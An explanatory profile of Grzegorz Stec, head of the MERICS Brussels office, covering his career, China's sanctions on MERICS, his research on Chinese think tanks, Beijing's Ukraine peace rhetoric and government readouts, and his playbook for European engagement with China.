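# Grzegorz Stec: career, research and public views of the head of the MERICS Brussels office

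## Who is Grzegorz Stec, and how did he come to head the MERICS Brussels office?

Grzegorz Stec is a Polish analyst of China's relations with Europe. He is a Senior Analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin research institute on contemporary China, and heads its Brussels office. He studies how Beijing deals with the European Union (EU) and its member states, and he runs the institute's outreach in Brussels, where the EU makes much of its China policy. Before joining MERICS, he studied in Krakow, Oxford and Beijing, and co-founded a consultancy in Beijing on China's overseas infrastructure programme.

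### MERICS and its office in Brussels

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in Berlin in November 2013. In *Getting China right* (2023), a MERICS statement for its tenth anniversary, the foundation's chairman, Wolfgang Rohe, recalled that Germany at the time had no institution offering academically sound and practically useful information about contemporary China. By 2023 the institute had more than 40 employees from some 15 countries and called itself Europe's largest research institute devoted to contemporary China. Its analysts publish research, talk to the press, and share their expertise with parliamentarians, ministries, companies and industry associations.

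Stiftung Mercator had put 33 million euros into MERICS by 2023 and promised another 12 million over the following five years. It is still the largest funder, providing 52.6 percent of the institute's funding in 2024, according to MERICS's *Transparency*, an overview of its income. The budget that year was just under 4 million euros. The German government also decided in 2024 to add 500,000 euros a year. France and Japan support the research under what MERICS calls a strategic partnership, and the German Foreign Office, the German Chancellery, two British government departments and the European Commission contributed to projects or publications. Another 240,000 euros, about 6 percent of the budget, came from 56 public and private member organisations that get privileged access to the institute's expertise.

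So the Commission and some of the governments to which Stec addresses his advice help pay for his employer's work. Under MERICS's rules, funders and members may not fix a result or policy stance in advance, and the institute may not lobby on specific legislation or accept money from anti-democratic actors or anyone beholden to them. Like many other research institutes, it is nonetheless in Germany's lobby register, where it has been listed since March 2022, and it advises the German parliament and government through its research. Outsiders can check who funds MERICS in the published figures, but it is harder for them to check how well it follows its rules.

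MERICS opened its Brussels office in 2019 to make the German institute more European. Before the opening, Stiftung Mercator described growing concern in Brussels and Berlin about China's economic and political moves in Central and Eastern Europe, and reported that Frank Pieke, then the director of MERICS, wanted Europeans to exchange views on China more closely. "We must make sure that other European voices are heard," Pieke said. Stec already specialised in Central and Eastern Europe, so it is unsurprising that the office hired him, although the connection is an inference.

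Part of the Brussels office's work is bringing people together for discussions. In February 2026, MERICS held a "Brussels Breakfast" with Jörg Wuttke, a former president of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, on where China's politics and economy were heading and what that meant for the EU. Researchers with their own subjects also work at the office. MERICS's *Experts*, a staff list from early 2025, places Rebecca Arcesati, a lead analyst, and François Chimits, a senior economist, in Brussels. Stec does not direct all of the institute's European policy work. In 2025 MERICS had a separate director for policy and European affairs, Abigaël Vasselier, who also led its foreign relations programme.

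### China's sanctions on the institute

On 22 March 2021 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced sanctions on ten European individuals and four institutions, including MERICS. It was retaliating for EU sanctions on Chinese officials whom the EU accused of human rights abuses in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. Liu (2021) reported in *Scholars Rally to Defend Colleagues Sanctioned by Beijing* that the ministry accused its targets of seriously harming China's sovereignty and interests and maliciously spreading falsehoods about the country. MERICS rejected the allegations and said it would keep presenting fact-based analysis.

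The choice of targets alarmed other researchers. The EU had targeted government officials, while Beijing's list included academics and institutes as well as politicians. The heads of several European institutes stressed this difference in the *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* from SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin. Hundreds of academics around the world signed a separate statement of support.

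The sanctions barred those affected from entering Chinese territory, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. Two and a half years later, MERICS said its staff had limited access to China, but added that China researchers elsewhere had the same problem as Beijing tightened control of information. Such limits make whatever Beijing chooses to publish more important to anyone who studies Chinese foreign policy.

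In late November 2022, less than two years after China imposed the sanctions, a Chinese delegation met MERICS. Two people briefed on the meeting told the South China Morning Post that the Chinese side seemed to want to step back from the sanctions. One of them, speaking anonymously, said the measures were due to expire the following March, but the sanctions on MERICS did not end then. In spring 2025, after months of contacts about restoring dialogue, China lifted its sanctions on serving members of the European Parliament but left MERICS and some former parliamentarians on the list, as Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) reported on 1 May. There is no firm public evidence of the institute's status after that date.

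### Krakow, Oxford and Beijing

Stec's own route to this institute ran through China. He took three bachelor's degrees at the Jagiellonian University in Krakow, in international relations, comparative studies of civilizations, and Asia studies. Two master's degrees followed. One is a Master of Science in Contemporary Chinese Studies from Oxford, where he held a Jenkins Memorial Scholarship. The other is a Master of Economics in China Studies from the Yenching Academy, a graduate college of Peking University. He studied Chinese at two other universities in the capital as well, Beijing Language and Culture University and Beijing Foreign Studies University. EIAS's *Grzegorz Stec* adds a graduate internship at the Polish embassy there to the list of degrees that MERICS gives. (EIAS is the European Institute for Asian Studies, a Brussels think tank.)

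None of these profiles gives graduation years, but the order of the two master's degrees is fairly clear. Yenching Academy's *Yenching Scholars Set Up Blog on the Belt and Road Initiative* places Stec in the 2016 intake and names Oxford as his university, which suggests he had finished or nearly finished his Oxford degree when he arrived in Beijing.

At Yenching he took a course on Chinese diplomacy and global governance taught by He Yafei, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. It focused on the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of roads, railways, ports and other infrastructure abroad that Xi Jinping launched in 2013. Stec prepared a team presentation with two other students, Ravi Prasad from Britain and Maximilian Römer from Germany. According to Peking University's *Voices of the Belt & Road from PKU alumnus Grzegorz Stec* (2019), the three had more to say than would fit in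 the presentation, so they started a blog and then began interviewing people who researched the initiative or did business in it. James Lalonde, an experienced entrepreneur in China, noticed the blog, and in 2018 the four founded a company, Belt and Road Advisory.

Belt and Road Advisory's *About US* lists a podcast, a blog and a bulletin in English and Chinese, along with advice on mergers, partner sourcing, deal brokering and help with funding. Its founders therefore had a commercial interest in the Belt and Road Initiative's success. By January 2019 the company had opened a second office, in the southern Chinese province of Hainan, and Stec was talking about adding more Chinese-language content and a blockchain platform that would give participants in the initiative a secure channel. He told the university that he hoped to "help the ancient Silk Road gain new life".

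His research in these years focused more narrowly on the "16+1", a format in which China met jointly with sixteen countries of Central and Eastern Europe. He did this work as an Associate Researcher at EIAS, a position he already held in 2017 and kept after joining MERICS. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, credited him with "remarkable contributions" to the field. Chinese state television also interviewed him about what the Belt and Road meant for Poland. According to a notice of the programme that EIAS (2017) posted in June of that year, he described a New Silk Road that would benefit Poland and the rest of the world, with Warsaw as a major stop on a freight railway from Wuhan to Madrid.

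That notice promotes a state broadcaster's programme and does not quote Stec directly, so it is weak evidence of what he thought. The 2019 interview is better evidence because it quotes him, but he was speaking to his old university about his own company. Together, they show that he began his career on good terms with Chinese institutions, in a business that depended on a flagship policy of the Chinese leadership. He later went to work for an institute that the same leadership put under sanctions. The profiles do not explain whether his opinion of the initiative had changed.

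### From analyst to head of office

Before joining MERICS, Stec also founded the EU-China Hub, a non-profit platform in Brussels, and contributed to Oxford Analytica, a firm that sells political and economic analysis to governments and companies. Little else is on record about the Hub. MERICS does not say when it began or ended, or name any of its publications. The Hub is separate from the "MERICS EU-China Hub", a page on which MERICS gathers its own work on EU-China relations.

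It is also not established when Stec joined MERICS, but it was after January 2019, when Peking University still described the consultancy as his lifelong career. He probably became head of the Brussels office between January 2024 and March 2025. ChinaFile's *Grzegorz Stec*, a contributor profile in an American online magazine on China, updated on 3 January 2024, lists him as an Analyst in the Brussels office. MERICS's March 2025 podcast *How China sees Europe during Trump 2.0, with Grzegorz Stec* introduces him as Head of the Brussels Office and Senior Analyst. The earlier date is less certain because profiles on other organisations' websites can be out of date, and EIAS still lists him as an Analyst.

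He held both titles in 2026, when he appeared in MERICS's *EU-China relations in 2026, with Grzegorz Stec* to discuss how Europe should respond to Chinese export controls on rare earths and American ambitions to acquire Greenland. In May 2026, his MERICS staff profile, *Grzegorz Stec*, still listed him as head of the institute's "presence and outreach in Brussels".

The same profile says that POLITICO, a news organisation that covers EU politics, put him on its "Power 40" list for Brussels in 2023. MaltaToday's *Metsola's head of office makes top 40 list of Brussels influencers* quotes the list's introduction, which says it was meant to identify the people "most effectively setting the agenda in politics, public policy and advocacy". POLITICO looked for those who work behind the scenes and whose names the public may not know. The places were numbered, and EUmatrix's *We were nominated among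 top influencers in the EU's Capital* puts that company's founder 28th, but MERICS does not give Stec's number.

The list reflected how influential POLITICO's journalists thought people were, and had little to do with research quality or good conduct. It also included Pier Antonio Panzeri, a former member of the European Parliament at the centre of the "Qatargate" corruption scandal. Stec's inclusion suggests that people in Brussels politics had noticed him and, if the ChinaFile profile was current, that they did so while he was still an Analyst.

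### His fields, and who makes China policy in the EU

MERICS now lists his main subject as EU-China relations, covering both China's stance towards Europe and the EU's attempts at a cohesive China policy. He follows China's relations with the member states, especially those in Central and Eastern Europe. He also works on Chinese foreign policy in general and on "hybrid interference", meaning pressure short of open conflict, such as disinformation or covert political influence. MERICS does not list technology policy or AI among his subjects. An older description on ChinaFile also lists the two sides' "strategic discourse" and relations between Poland and China, but does not mention interference.

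A "cohesive China policy" is a subject for research because no single authority sets Europe's China policy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs trade policy for the whole bloc. Foreign and security policy rests mainly with the national governments, which usually have to agree unanimously before the EU can act, and each government also has its own relations with Beijing. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has led the push for a tougher line even though her office has no formal foreign policy role, as the Taipei Times (2023) pointed out.

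This division has produced uneven results. Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted the EU's trade defences among its successes, including the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows the EU to retaliate when another country uses economic pressure against it. It cited the controversy over French President Emmanuel Macron's remarks on China and Taiwan as an example of disunity. OSW, a Polish state-funded institute for eastern studies, finds that most member states assess the threats from China in the same way but cannot agree on concrete measures, which allows Beijing to exploit their separate interests. Think Visegrad, a network of Central European think tanks, considers unity on China impossible because those interests diverge so much.

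In November 2020, Stec wrote *Power from Within* for CHOICE, a Prague-based platform on China's role in Central and Eastern Europe. He observed wide agreement that the EU should speak to China with a single voice, and said the bloc still had to step up its response to the challenges Beijing posed to its interests and values.

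## How does he study what Beijing tells the outside world?

Stec works largely from what Chinese officials and scholars publish. He follows how their wording changes, looks for what they leave out, and asks which audience they have in mind. The best examples are a 2024 report on Chinese think tanks and a 2025 analysis of government statements on the war in Ukraine. He has taken a similar approach to official summaries of diplomatic meetings and Chinese experts' comments on Greenland.

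Both studies draw on "discourse power", a term from Chinese politics for China's capacity to set the norms, topics and language of international debate. Party leaders think the country still lags behind the West in this. *Image control*, an earlier MERICS report that Stec wrote with three co-authors, describes four ways Beijing tries to catch up (Drinhausen, Ohlberg and colleagues, 2023). Beijing spreads favourable content and sometimes disinformation, and it gets foreigners and Chinese citizens abroad to repeat its views. It uses threats and economic pressure to silence critics. It also restricts what outsiders can learn about China, for example by refusing visas, taking databases offline or making Chinese academics seek approval before they meet foreigners.

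### How the party supervises think tanks

Think tanks are among the organisations that Beijing expects to build discourse power. Grünberg and Stec (2024), in *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, asked how much independence Chinese think tanks still have under Xi Jinping, and what Europeans who meet them should know. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the report, and MERICS kept editorial control. Stec and Nis Grünberg, a lead analyst at MERICS, used party and government documents, the institutes' own websites, comments in the foreign press and four case studies. They took the number of active think tanks, 1,928, from a 2022 Chinese directory.

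They divided the think tanks by how closely each is tied to the party and the state. "Official" think tanks are units of party or government bodies, run by party secretaries who hold a rank in the bureaucracy. These think tanks have the most influence on policy and the least freedom in their research, although their staff may argue quite openly in private. "Semi-official" institutes belong to a university or another public organisation, which supervises them. The Chongyang Institute at Renmin University in Beijing, for example, gets most of its money from private sources, but the university's party committee can veto its activities and start disciplinary measures.

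"Civil" think tanks have no public parent organisation. They register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, and since 2017 they have also needed a sponsor, either a government department or the Federation of Social Science. The sponsor reviews their political work, staffing, seminars and foreign contacts. A think tank that loses its sponsor can lose its registration. These think tanks have the least influence on policy, and many struggle to get data.

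Leaders also influence what the institutes study through written comments known as *pishi*. A leader who finds a think tank's report useful may sign it, add an instruction or request more work, such as a study of urban transport or background for a meeting with foreign officials. The request can come with funding. Institutes compete for these comments because they are also a measure of influence. Hu Angang, who ran an institute at Tsinghua University, explained United Nations and World Bank reports to the leadership, and Li Keqiang, then premier, is said to have marked some of Hu's work with approval. Outsiders cannot see the comments, so the report can describe the system but not how much research it redirects.

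The party has also given some institutes the special advisory status of "national high-end think tank". It wanted 50 to 100 of them. Grünberg and Stec found 29 in public sources, all official bodies, public universities or institutes attached to these. The think tanks' work can reach the top leaders, and the party also expects them to explain its policies at home and promote China's views abroad.

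Conditions became much harder for institutes that criticised policy from outside. Five economics professors founded the Unirule Institute of Economics in 1993 to promote market reforms, and it regularly did well in an international ranking by the University of Pennsylvania. Grünberg and Stec doubt that it had much effect on national policy, given how critical it was. The authorities still forced it to close in 2019, despite its international reputation. Grünberg and Stec do not say how many other institutes closed, so this one case cannot show how common closures were.

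### An "unofficial diplomat" in Brussels

Each of the four case studies covers an institution with a different role. The State Council's Development Research Center advises China's cabinet on domestic policy, while the Chongyang Institute explains official positions to the Chinese public. The China Institute of International Studies advises the Foreign Ministry, which runs it. The Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a private think tank founded in Beijing in 2008, mostly talks to foreigners and is particularly active in Brussels.

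CCG calls itself China's largest independent think tank. On its website, it says that it is not an organ of the party or the government, and that its money comes from private Chinese companies and multinationals. Grünberg and Stec call it an "unofficial diplomat". Its staff can explain Beijing's positions more flexibly than officials can, and they can try out ideas on foreigners without the Chinese government having formally proposed them.

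The evidence against CCG's independence is circumstantial. Its founder, Wang Huiyao, sat until 2021 on the council of an association for Chinese people who have studied abroad, which says it works under the guidance of the United Front Work Department, a party body that cultivates allies for the party. Grünberg and Stec conclude that CCG is probably closer to the party-state than it admits, but acknowledge that they have no direct confirmation. The report mentions CCG's response that it is neither a government nor a party body. Wang's council seat is weak evidence of control, but the warning to Europeans does not depend on it, because according to the report every civil think tank has an official sponsor that reviews its foreign exchanges.

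Grünberg and Stec found that such institutes' messages to foreigners usually contest the American-led order, promote China as a partner, or deter other countries from crossing Beijing's red lines on matters such as Taiwan. Their examples of promotion include a March 2022 New York Times article in which Wang offered China as a neutral mediator between Russia and Ukraine. With Europeans, Chinese think tankers like to praise strategic autonomy, the EU's aim of being able to act on its own, which they take to mean distance from Washington. Grünberg and Stec support these findings with selected quotations but do not say how often each message appears.

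Some Chinese scholars do not fit the pattern. Feng Yujun of Fudan University has consistently criticised Russia's invasion and called on China to distance itself from Moscow. Grünberg and Stec offer three explanations for statements that depart from the official line:

- The author may be speaking sincerely, at some personal risk.
- The authorities may tolerate the criticism because it is useful, for instance by encouraging Western hopes of separating China from Russia.
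- The party may have arranged the criticism to make a friendly voice more credible.

They suggest that texts in foreign languages or foreign outlets are more likely to serve the party's purposes, though Chinese-language texts can too. This caution is sensible but hard to test. If loyal statements count as official messaging and critical ones might too, nobody can tell from the text alone whether a scholar is independent.

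Grünberg and Stec still advise Europeans to keep talking to these institutes. Before the pandemic, a delegation of Chinese think tankers came to Brussels about every two months, and the visits have since resumed. These visits keep a conversation going when official relations are bad. But the institutes closest to policymakers are also the most tightly controlled, so Europeans cannot get information from them without also getting Beijing's messaging. Grünberg and Stec therefore recommend finding out whom a Chinese partner answers to and learning the current talking points to recognise them.

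In October 2023, CCG held a seminar at which prominent Chinese think tankers complained that they needed approval to travel or meet foreigners, and that they had to repeat official language that persuaded nobody. The seminar is among the report's main evidence of discontent, and a European who had dismissed CCG as a mouthpiece would have missed it.

The advice to stay in contact suits a funder that works with think tanks abroad. But the report describes party control so bluntly that it hardly seems meant to promote such contacts.

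### "Peace" without terms

China's offer to mediate in Ukraine became more important to Europe in early 2025, when Donald Trump opened talks with Moscow. Stec examined the offer with Eva Seiwert, a senior analyst at MERICS, in an article for EUvsDisinfo, the EU diplomatic service's project against disinformation. Res Publica, a Lithuanian centre for civil resistance, republished the article on 7 March as *China on peace in Ukraine* (2025). MERICS's *Image control*, in which Stec was involved, had earlier recommended a stronger mandate for EUvsDisinfo so that it would cover China as well as Russia.

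Stec and Seiwert studied how Beijing's account of the war had changed, what purpose it served, and how close it was to Russia's. They reviewed 68 Chinese government statements from May to December 2024, along with the main documents from earlier in the war. They take a side, calling the invasion illegal and putting Beijing's name for the war, the "Ukraine crisis", in quotation marks, but the Chinese statements are public, so readers can check them.

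The first of the earlier documents set out general principles in March 2022, and a 12-point paper followed in February 2023. Many observers took that paper for a peace plan, but MERICS's *The peace plan that wasn’t* pointed out that Chinese officials had only announced a position paper. Xi added four principles in April 2024. The sample of 68 begins with the six-point text that China and Brazil issued jointly that May.

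Stec and Seiwert found that Chinese officials talked a great deal about peace but did not say clearly what a settlement should contain. The officials mostly proposed rules for how the war should be fought, blamed the West for starting and prolonging it, and treated Russia's demands as legitimate. The six points in *Common Understandings Between China and Brazil* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, largely support this finding. The two countries ask all parties not to expand the battlefield, escalate the fighting or provoke each other. They support prisoner exchanges, oppose attacks on nuclear plants, and back a peace conference that both Russia and Ukraine recognise. These are real proposals, but none deals with where the border should run, whether Russian troops should leave, or who would protect Ukraine afterwards.

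Stec and Seiwert argue that the Chinese wording does not treat the two sides equally. One of their examples is the recurring phrase that the "legitimate security concerns of all states" must be respected. Their argument weakens a possible defence of Beijing, that a mediator should leave the terms to the two sides.

Stec and Seiwert read the phrase alongside Beijing's explanation of the war, in which the United States and its allies caused the crisis by expanding NATO and threatening Russia's security. In that account, the security concern is Russia's, even though "all states" sounds fair because it includes Ukraine. Calling the concern "legitimate" accepts part of Russia's case before any talks begin, and "all states" puts the invader on the same level as the country it attacked. Officials also favor Russia by not condemning it for violating Ukraine's sovereignty, even though a Foreign Ministry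 spokesman accused the United States in June 2024 of undermining other countries' sovereignty with its sanctions.

The wording was still in use in May 2025, when, according to China's State Council, China and Brazil again called for a settlement that would address "the legitimate concerns of all parties" and examine the "root cause" of the crisis.

This reading is persuasive, but it relies on the other statements, because the phrase alone does not favour Russia. A resemblance to Russian rhetoric also does not prove that Beijing borrowed it. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China’s and Russia’s narratives on Ukraine* traces the main ideas behind China's rhetorical support to concepts that China developed in the 1990s. Stec and Seiwert usually say only that Chinese and Russian messages align, which could be true whether China borrowed its ideas or developed them itself. But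 they say that a Chinese statement that Russians and Ukrainians share a land and a history reproduces Russian narratives.

### From words to aims

Stec and Seiwert compare China's peace rhetoric to a shield and a sword. As a shield, it obscures Beijing's support for Russia and helps keep the war from growing into a confrontation between blocs. As a sword, it discredits the United States and lets China pose as the voice of the Global South. They add that Beijing opposes any peace unfavourable to Russia, partly because it fears a change of power in Moscow.

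Public statements are good evidence of what Beijing wants others to believe, whom it blames and when its line changes, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders want in private. For instance, the authors infer that Beijing fears a change of power in Moscow, but they quote no Chinese official who says so.

They compare China's words with its conduct. China stayed away from a peace conference in Switzerland. By some estimates, it supplies about 70 percent of the machine tools and 90 percent of the microelectronics that Russia imports. This is strong evidence that China is not impartial, though it does not explain why.

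Chinese officials boast that more than 100 countries have responded positively to the six points. Stec and Seiwert caution that nobody can measure the rhetoric's effect accurately, and that some governments may praise the proposal to get something else from China. Even the BRICS group, to which China and Brazil both belong, did not mention the proposal by name in its summit declaration.

The article does not list the 68 statements, explain how the authors chose them, or report how many contain each phrase. These omissions matter more when the authors call a phrase "recurring" or say that officials "frequently" condemn the West than they do for the finding that peace terms are missing, which a critic could refute by producing a statement that contains some.

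Official statements also leave out much of what people in China read about the war. MERICS has published an analysis in which two other groups, the New Geopolitics Research Network and Doublethink Lab, examined 1,800 posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. The posts all came from verified accounts with at least 100,000 followers and were far more hostile to Ukraine than China's established media. Official language is much milder than these posts, which are not government policy.

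In July 2025, a few months after the article appeared, Foreign Minister Wang Yi reportedly told the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, in private that China could not accept Russia losing its war against Ukraine. Paton Walsh reported the remark for CNN in *China tells EU it can’t accept Russia losing its war against Ukraine*, citing an official briefed on the talks. The remark surprised many people in Brussels, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2025), but it agreed with what Stec and Seiwert had concluded from public texts and China's conduct. Wang's reported reason differed from the one they had inferred about Moscow. He feared that after a Russian defeat the United States could turn its full attention to China.

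Beijing may also put pressure on Russia in private. In July 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that China had given Vladimir Putin "a kind of ultimatum", apparently to prevent further escalation (Meier, 2026, *Selenskyj berichtet von Nato-Gipfel*). If Zelensky was right, this fits Stec and Seiwert's view that China wants to contain the war, but a study of public statements is likely to miss a private warning like this.

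## How does he think European governments should deal with Beijing?

Stec wants European governments to keep talking to Beijing but to prepare far better. In his view, many go to China without clear aims, let Beijing describe the meeting afterwards and accept promises they cannot check. He developed this criticism from 2023 onwards, and in late 2025 he published recommendations that he calls a playbook.

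### Is Europe as disunited as it looks?

In April 2023, on his way back from Beijing, Macron suggested that Europe should keep its distance from the tensions between China and the United States over Taiwan. Diplomats and analysts complained that he had set back the EU's efforts to form a coherent China policy, according to The Irish Times' *Macron’s Taiwan remarks expose EU divisions on China* (2023). In *De-risking Macron’s China Policy Debacle*, published in The Wire China, Stec asked whether the EU was really as disunited as it seemed. He regretted the damage all the more because Macron had apparently wanted to project unity. Macron had invited von der Leyen to join him in China, but then missed a chance to support her plan for "de-risking", which means reducing economic dependence on China and the security risks it poses without cutting ties.

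Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, took a calm view of the same visit. It said Macron had been disruptive, but that member states had been moving towards a more demanding China policy for at least five years and that he agreed with von der Leyen on de-risking. In 2025, Stec put much of the blame for Europe's diverging messages on national governments. He argued that their failure to work out what they want from China contributes as much as their opposing views. This diagnosis is fairly hopeful, because governments can write a strategy more easily than they can give up their interests.

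His evidence on national governments comes mainly from *The Europe-China Resilience Audit* (Stec and Legarda, 2024), which compares ten EU countries and the United Kingdom. It defines resilience as the ability to manage risks without compromising long-term development, and uses 98 indicators covering the economy, security, politics and society. Some indicators measure how exposed a country is, for example through its trade with China. Others record what its government has done about such risks, such as screening foreign investments. The most vulnerable or most resilient country in the group sets the benchmark for each indicator, so the scores show how the eleven countries compare but not whether any of them is safe.

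Sweden and the Netherlands had done the most, but neither was a complete model. In 2022 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had a 72 percent share of the Dutch 5G network, the highest in the group. Exposure varied greatly, with Germany sending about 7 percent of its exports to China and Lithuania 0.6 percent. Only Germany had published a full China strategy, while the Netherlands and Sweden had shorter papers from 2019. Governments did better and acted more consistently where the EU has powers of its own and had pushed for specific policies.

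Hungary has strong laws on paper but continues to seek closer ties with Beijing and to challenge protective measures elsewhere in Europe. Stec and Legarda take this as a warning against a "toolbox mentality", in which governments collect policy instruments without the will to use them. Hungary is also a problem for the audit, because laws are easier to count than political will. Stec and Legarda acknowledge this and add written country profiles. They published only overall scores for each area, partly because a full list of a country's weak points could help someone exploit them. This precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check how the scores were reached.

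A year later, MERICS's *Member states’ resilience efforts fall short of looming challenges* (2025) found no improvement in protective measures in 26 of 44 areas, four for each country. Some economic vulnerabilities had shrunk, but largely because China had raised barriers and European companies were exporting less to it. Most member states had no standing arrangement for coordinating their ministries on China, and in many the ministries consulted each other only before an important visit. Stec co-wrote this update with five others, according to CORDIS's *Dealing with a Resurgent China*, an EU record of the research project that paid for the audit.

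### Who describes the meeting

Stec's study *How Europe is throwing the strategic communication game with China*, published in 2025 as part of the audit, examined the readouts (official summaries) that governments issued after their leaders' meetings and calls with Chinese counterparts between 2019 and 2024. Fewer than 40 percent of China's English readouts had a matching English readout from the European side. The European readouts were on average 40 percent shorter and much less detailed.

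He thinks this matters first of all for press coverage. When journalists have no timely European account of a meeting, they often use the Chinese one. The public then gets upbeat news about a summit alongside regular reports about the risks of depending on China. This makes it harder for a government to explain why it wants to put tariffs on Chinese electric cars or block a Chinese investment, especially if that will cost people money.

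Many member states do not regularly brief each other or the EU institutions on their talks with China, so they rely on these summaries for a first impression of what another government discussed. If only Beijing's version is available, they may think that government has moved closer to China than it has. Stec argues that this gives Beijing room to make European countries compete for its favour, which weakens the EU's common policy.

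Partners outside Europe, particularly in the Global South, have even less information. Stec illustrates the risk with a meeting of the Chinese, Japanese and South Korean trade ministers in spring 2025, three days before Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs. The Chinese readout led to headlines that the three countries would respond to American tariffs together. South Korea called this exaggerated and Japan said it was untrue, but by then the story had been reported worldwide.

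The European example is the Munich Security Conference of February 2025, where Wang Yi spoke warmly about cooperation with Europe and said Europeans should take part in any peace talks on Ukraine. He met Kaja Kallas for the EU, Olaf Scholz (then German chancellor) and the foreign ministers of France, Germany and Spain. China issued many readouts, but on the European side only the EU and France issued any. According to Stec, the media then focused on an apparent rapprochement and ignored the remaining disputes, above all China's support for Russia.

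The figures show that the gap exists, but not how much harm it does. Stec does not count how often European media relied on Chinese readouts, and Wang's friendly speech might have produced similar headlines anyway. He also counted only English texts. A German journalist can use a summary in German, so the figures are better evidence of what foreign governments can read than of coverage at home. His argument about the other capitals is therefore the most convincing of the three.

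He recommends that governments:

- set out a long-term approach to China in public, in guidelines or a major speech;
- explain their aims before a meeting, as Scholz did before his visit in 2022;
- publish a full readout soon afterwards, ideally referring back to those aims;
- give the units that deal with foreign disinformation more staff and knowledge on China, since most of them concentrate on Russia;
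- brief other EU governments and experts at home;
- keep to the language that EU leaders have already agreed on China, for example on Taiwan and the war in Ukraine.

Most of this means changing habits, which is fairly easy. The last recommendation is harder, because visiting leaders often want to please their hosts. Besides Macron, Stec mentions the Polish president Andrzej Duda, who in June 2024 was reluctant to speak clearly in public about Beijing's support for Russia, and the Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez, who called China a "defender of peace" a few months later.

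Stec wants Europe to "speak with one strong, credible voice". CEIAS (2026), a Central European think tank on Asia, doubts that this is the right goal. It argues that the EU should coordinate its messaging without making it uniform or imitating China's centralised approach, because the many governments, companies, media and civic groups that speak for Europe can be an asset. The two views are fairly close in practice, since Stec asks governments to brief each other and respect agreed positions, and both leave room for disagreement among journalists and citizens. But CEIAS is right that a single voice is a poor measure of success for a union of 27 countries.

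### The playbook

Stec's *Resilient engagement playbook* appeared in late 2025. The German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, had just postponed an October trip to China, and Macron, Scholz's successor Friedrich Merz and the British prime minister Keir Starmer were expected to go there soon. Stec uses "resilient engagement" to mean talking to Beijing in ways that limit the risks the talks themselves create. MERICS's director, Mikko Huotari, had already recommended "resilient engagement" in July 2025 in *Engaging in times of tension*, a MERICS forum of European and Chinese experts that Stec ran.

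Stec sees these talks mainly as a way to manage crises, limit damage and coexist, and does not expect much cooperation from them. Talks about rare earths, for instance, softened the effect of China's export restrictions on European industry. Open channels also help after incidents such as the alleged aiming of a laser at a German aircraft by a Chinese warship in the Red Sea. China will have a say on global problems such as climate change and the regulation of AI whether or not it is a constructive partner. Top-level meetings are also one of the few ways to get past the party's echo chamber, correct its misreadings of Europe and warn it against particular actions.

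But the talks can also do harm. Beijing has used them to divide Europeans and to mislead Europe's partners with its account of a meeting. It can also use a planned visit to delay measures it dislikes, because a government whose prime minister is about to travel to China may put them off and lose months on something urgent. In other cases China has not done what it promised. On a MERICS podcast in January 2026, Stec called his answer to these risks "diplomatic de-risking, but not diplomatic decoupling".

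He groups his advice under the words "safe", "smart" and "selective". To make talks safe, a government should assess their risks and drawbacks beforehand and make sure the talks do not delay protective measures it has already planned. It should also announce its aim before the meeting, report on the meeting right afterwards (the subject of his work on readouts), and keep to the EU's line.

"Smart" means that a government should know how a meeting serves its long-term interests, preferably on the basis of a written China strategy that it reviews regularly. The purpose can be to reach an agreement, but also to deter Beijing from an action, pass on information or see how Chinese officials react to an idea. Ministries should coordinate with each other, with the EU and with trusted partners, because Beijing may hold back if several governments give it the same message at the same time. Stec also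 wants governments to consult companies, academics and civic groups, which have their own dealings with China, and to give them clear recommendations in return.

The "selective" steps apply when a government wants to cooperate. It should tie the cooperation to concrete benchmarks with deadlines that someone other than Beijing can verify and, if possible, get Beijing to make its commitments in public. Agreements should consist of separate parts, with "snap-back" clauses that allow Europeans to scale down or suspend a part if China does not deliver. Progress on what China wants would then depend on progress on what the EU wants.

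Much of this would be sensible with any difficult government. The advice on stalling is more specific and probably the most useful, because a government can easily tell itself it is only waiting a few weeks for a better moment.

### Two agreements that disappointed

The playbook gives two examples of agreements with China that went badly. Stec does not say which of his recommendations apply to each, but this is fairly clear.

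Italy signed a memorandum on the Belt and Road Initiative in late March 2019. Gupta noted in *China-European Union Economic Ties* that it was the first G7 country to do so, only days after the European Commission had described China as a "systemic rival". Stec considers the memorandum too broad and vague. Progress was disappointing, and in December 2023 Italy stopped the agreement from renewing automatically.

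A clear purpose and a few benchmarks would have helped Italy most. If it had written down what it expected and by when, it could have judged the results much earlier. Dividing the agreement into parts with suspension clauses would have let it drop whatever was not working without the diplomatic trouble of leaving the whole initiative. Coordinating with the EU might have made Rome reconsider signing. None of these steps would have guaranteed better results, and Beijing might have refused a stricter text or signed it and missed the targets.

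The 2021 agreement between the EU and China on geographical indications failed in a different way. Geographical indications are protected names for products from a particular place, such as Champagne. The agreement was specific, covering 100 European and 100 Chinese products. But Chinese law does not contain enough provisions for bringing dedicated court cases about these names, so producers with a protected name can still lack a good way to defend it.

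To solve this, the EU needed a benchmark for enforcement, such as a deadline for China to change its law, and a right to suspend the protection of Chinese names if China missed it. More detail about the products would not have helped. But if the EU used that right, China could stop protecting European names in return, and European producers would lose the limited protection they have. The threat of suspension is therefore credible only if the EU can do without the agreement.

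### Firm in private, friendly in public

The German political scientists Nadine Godehardt and Maximilian Mayer think the tone of European policy needs more attention than its instruments. They made this case in *Brussels Needs a New Narrative on China-EU Relations* (May 2026), an article in the Asian affairs magazine The Diplomat that was not a reply to Stec. They argue that Europe and China have forgotten how to speak to one another, and that Brussels underestimates how much Beijing cares about face, respectful language and a positive vision of the future. Their main example is Trump's visit to Beijing that spring. They say friendly words and gestures helped to stabilise relations, while the private negotiations remained intensely confrontational.

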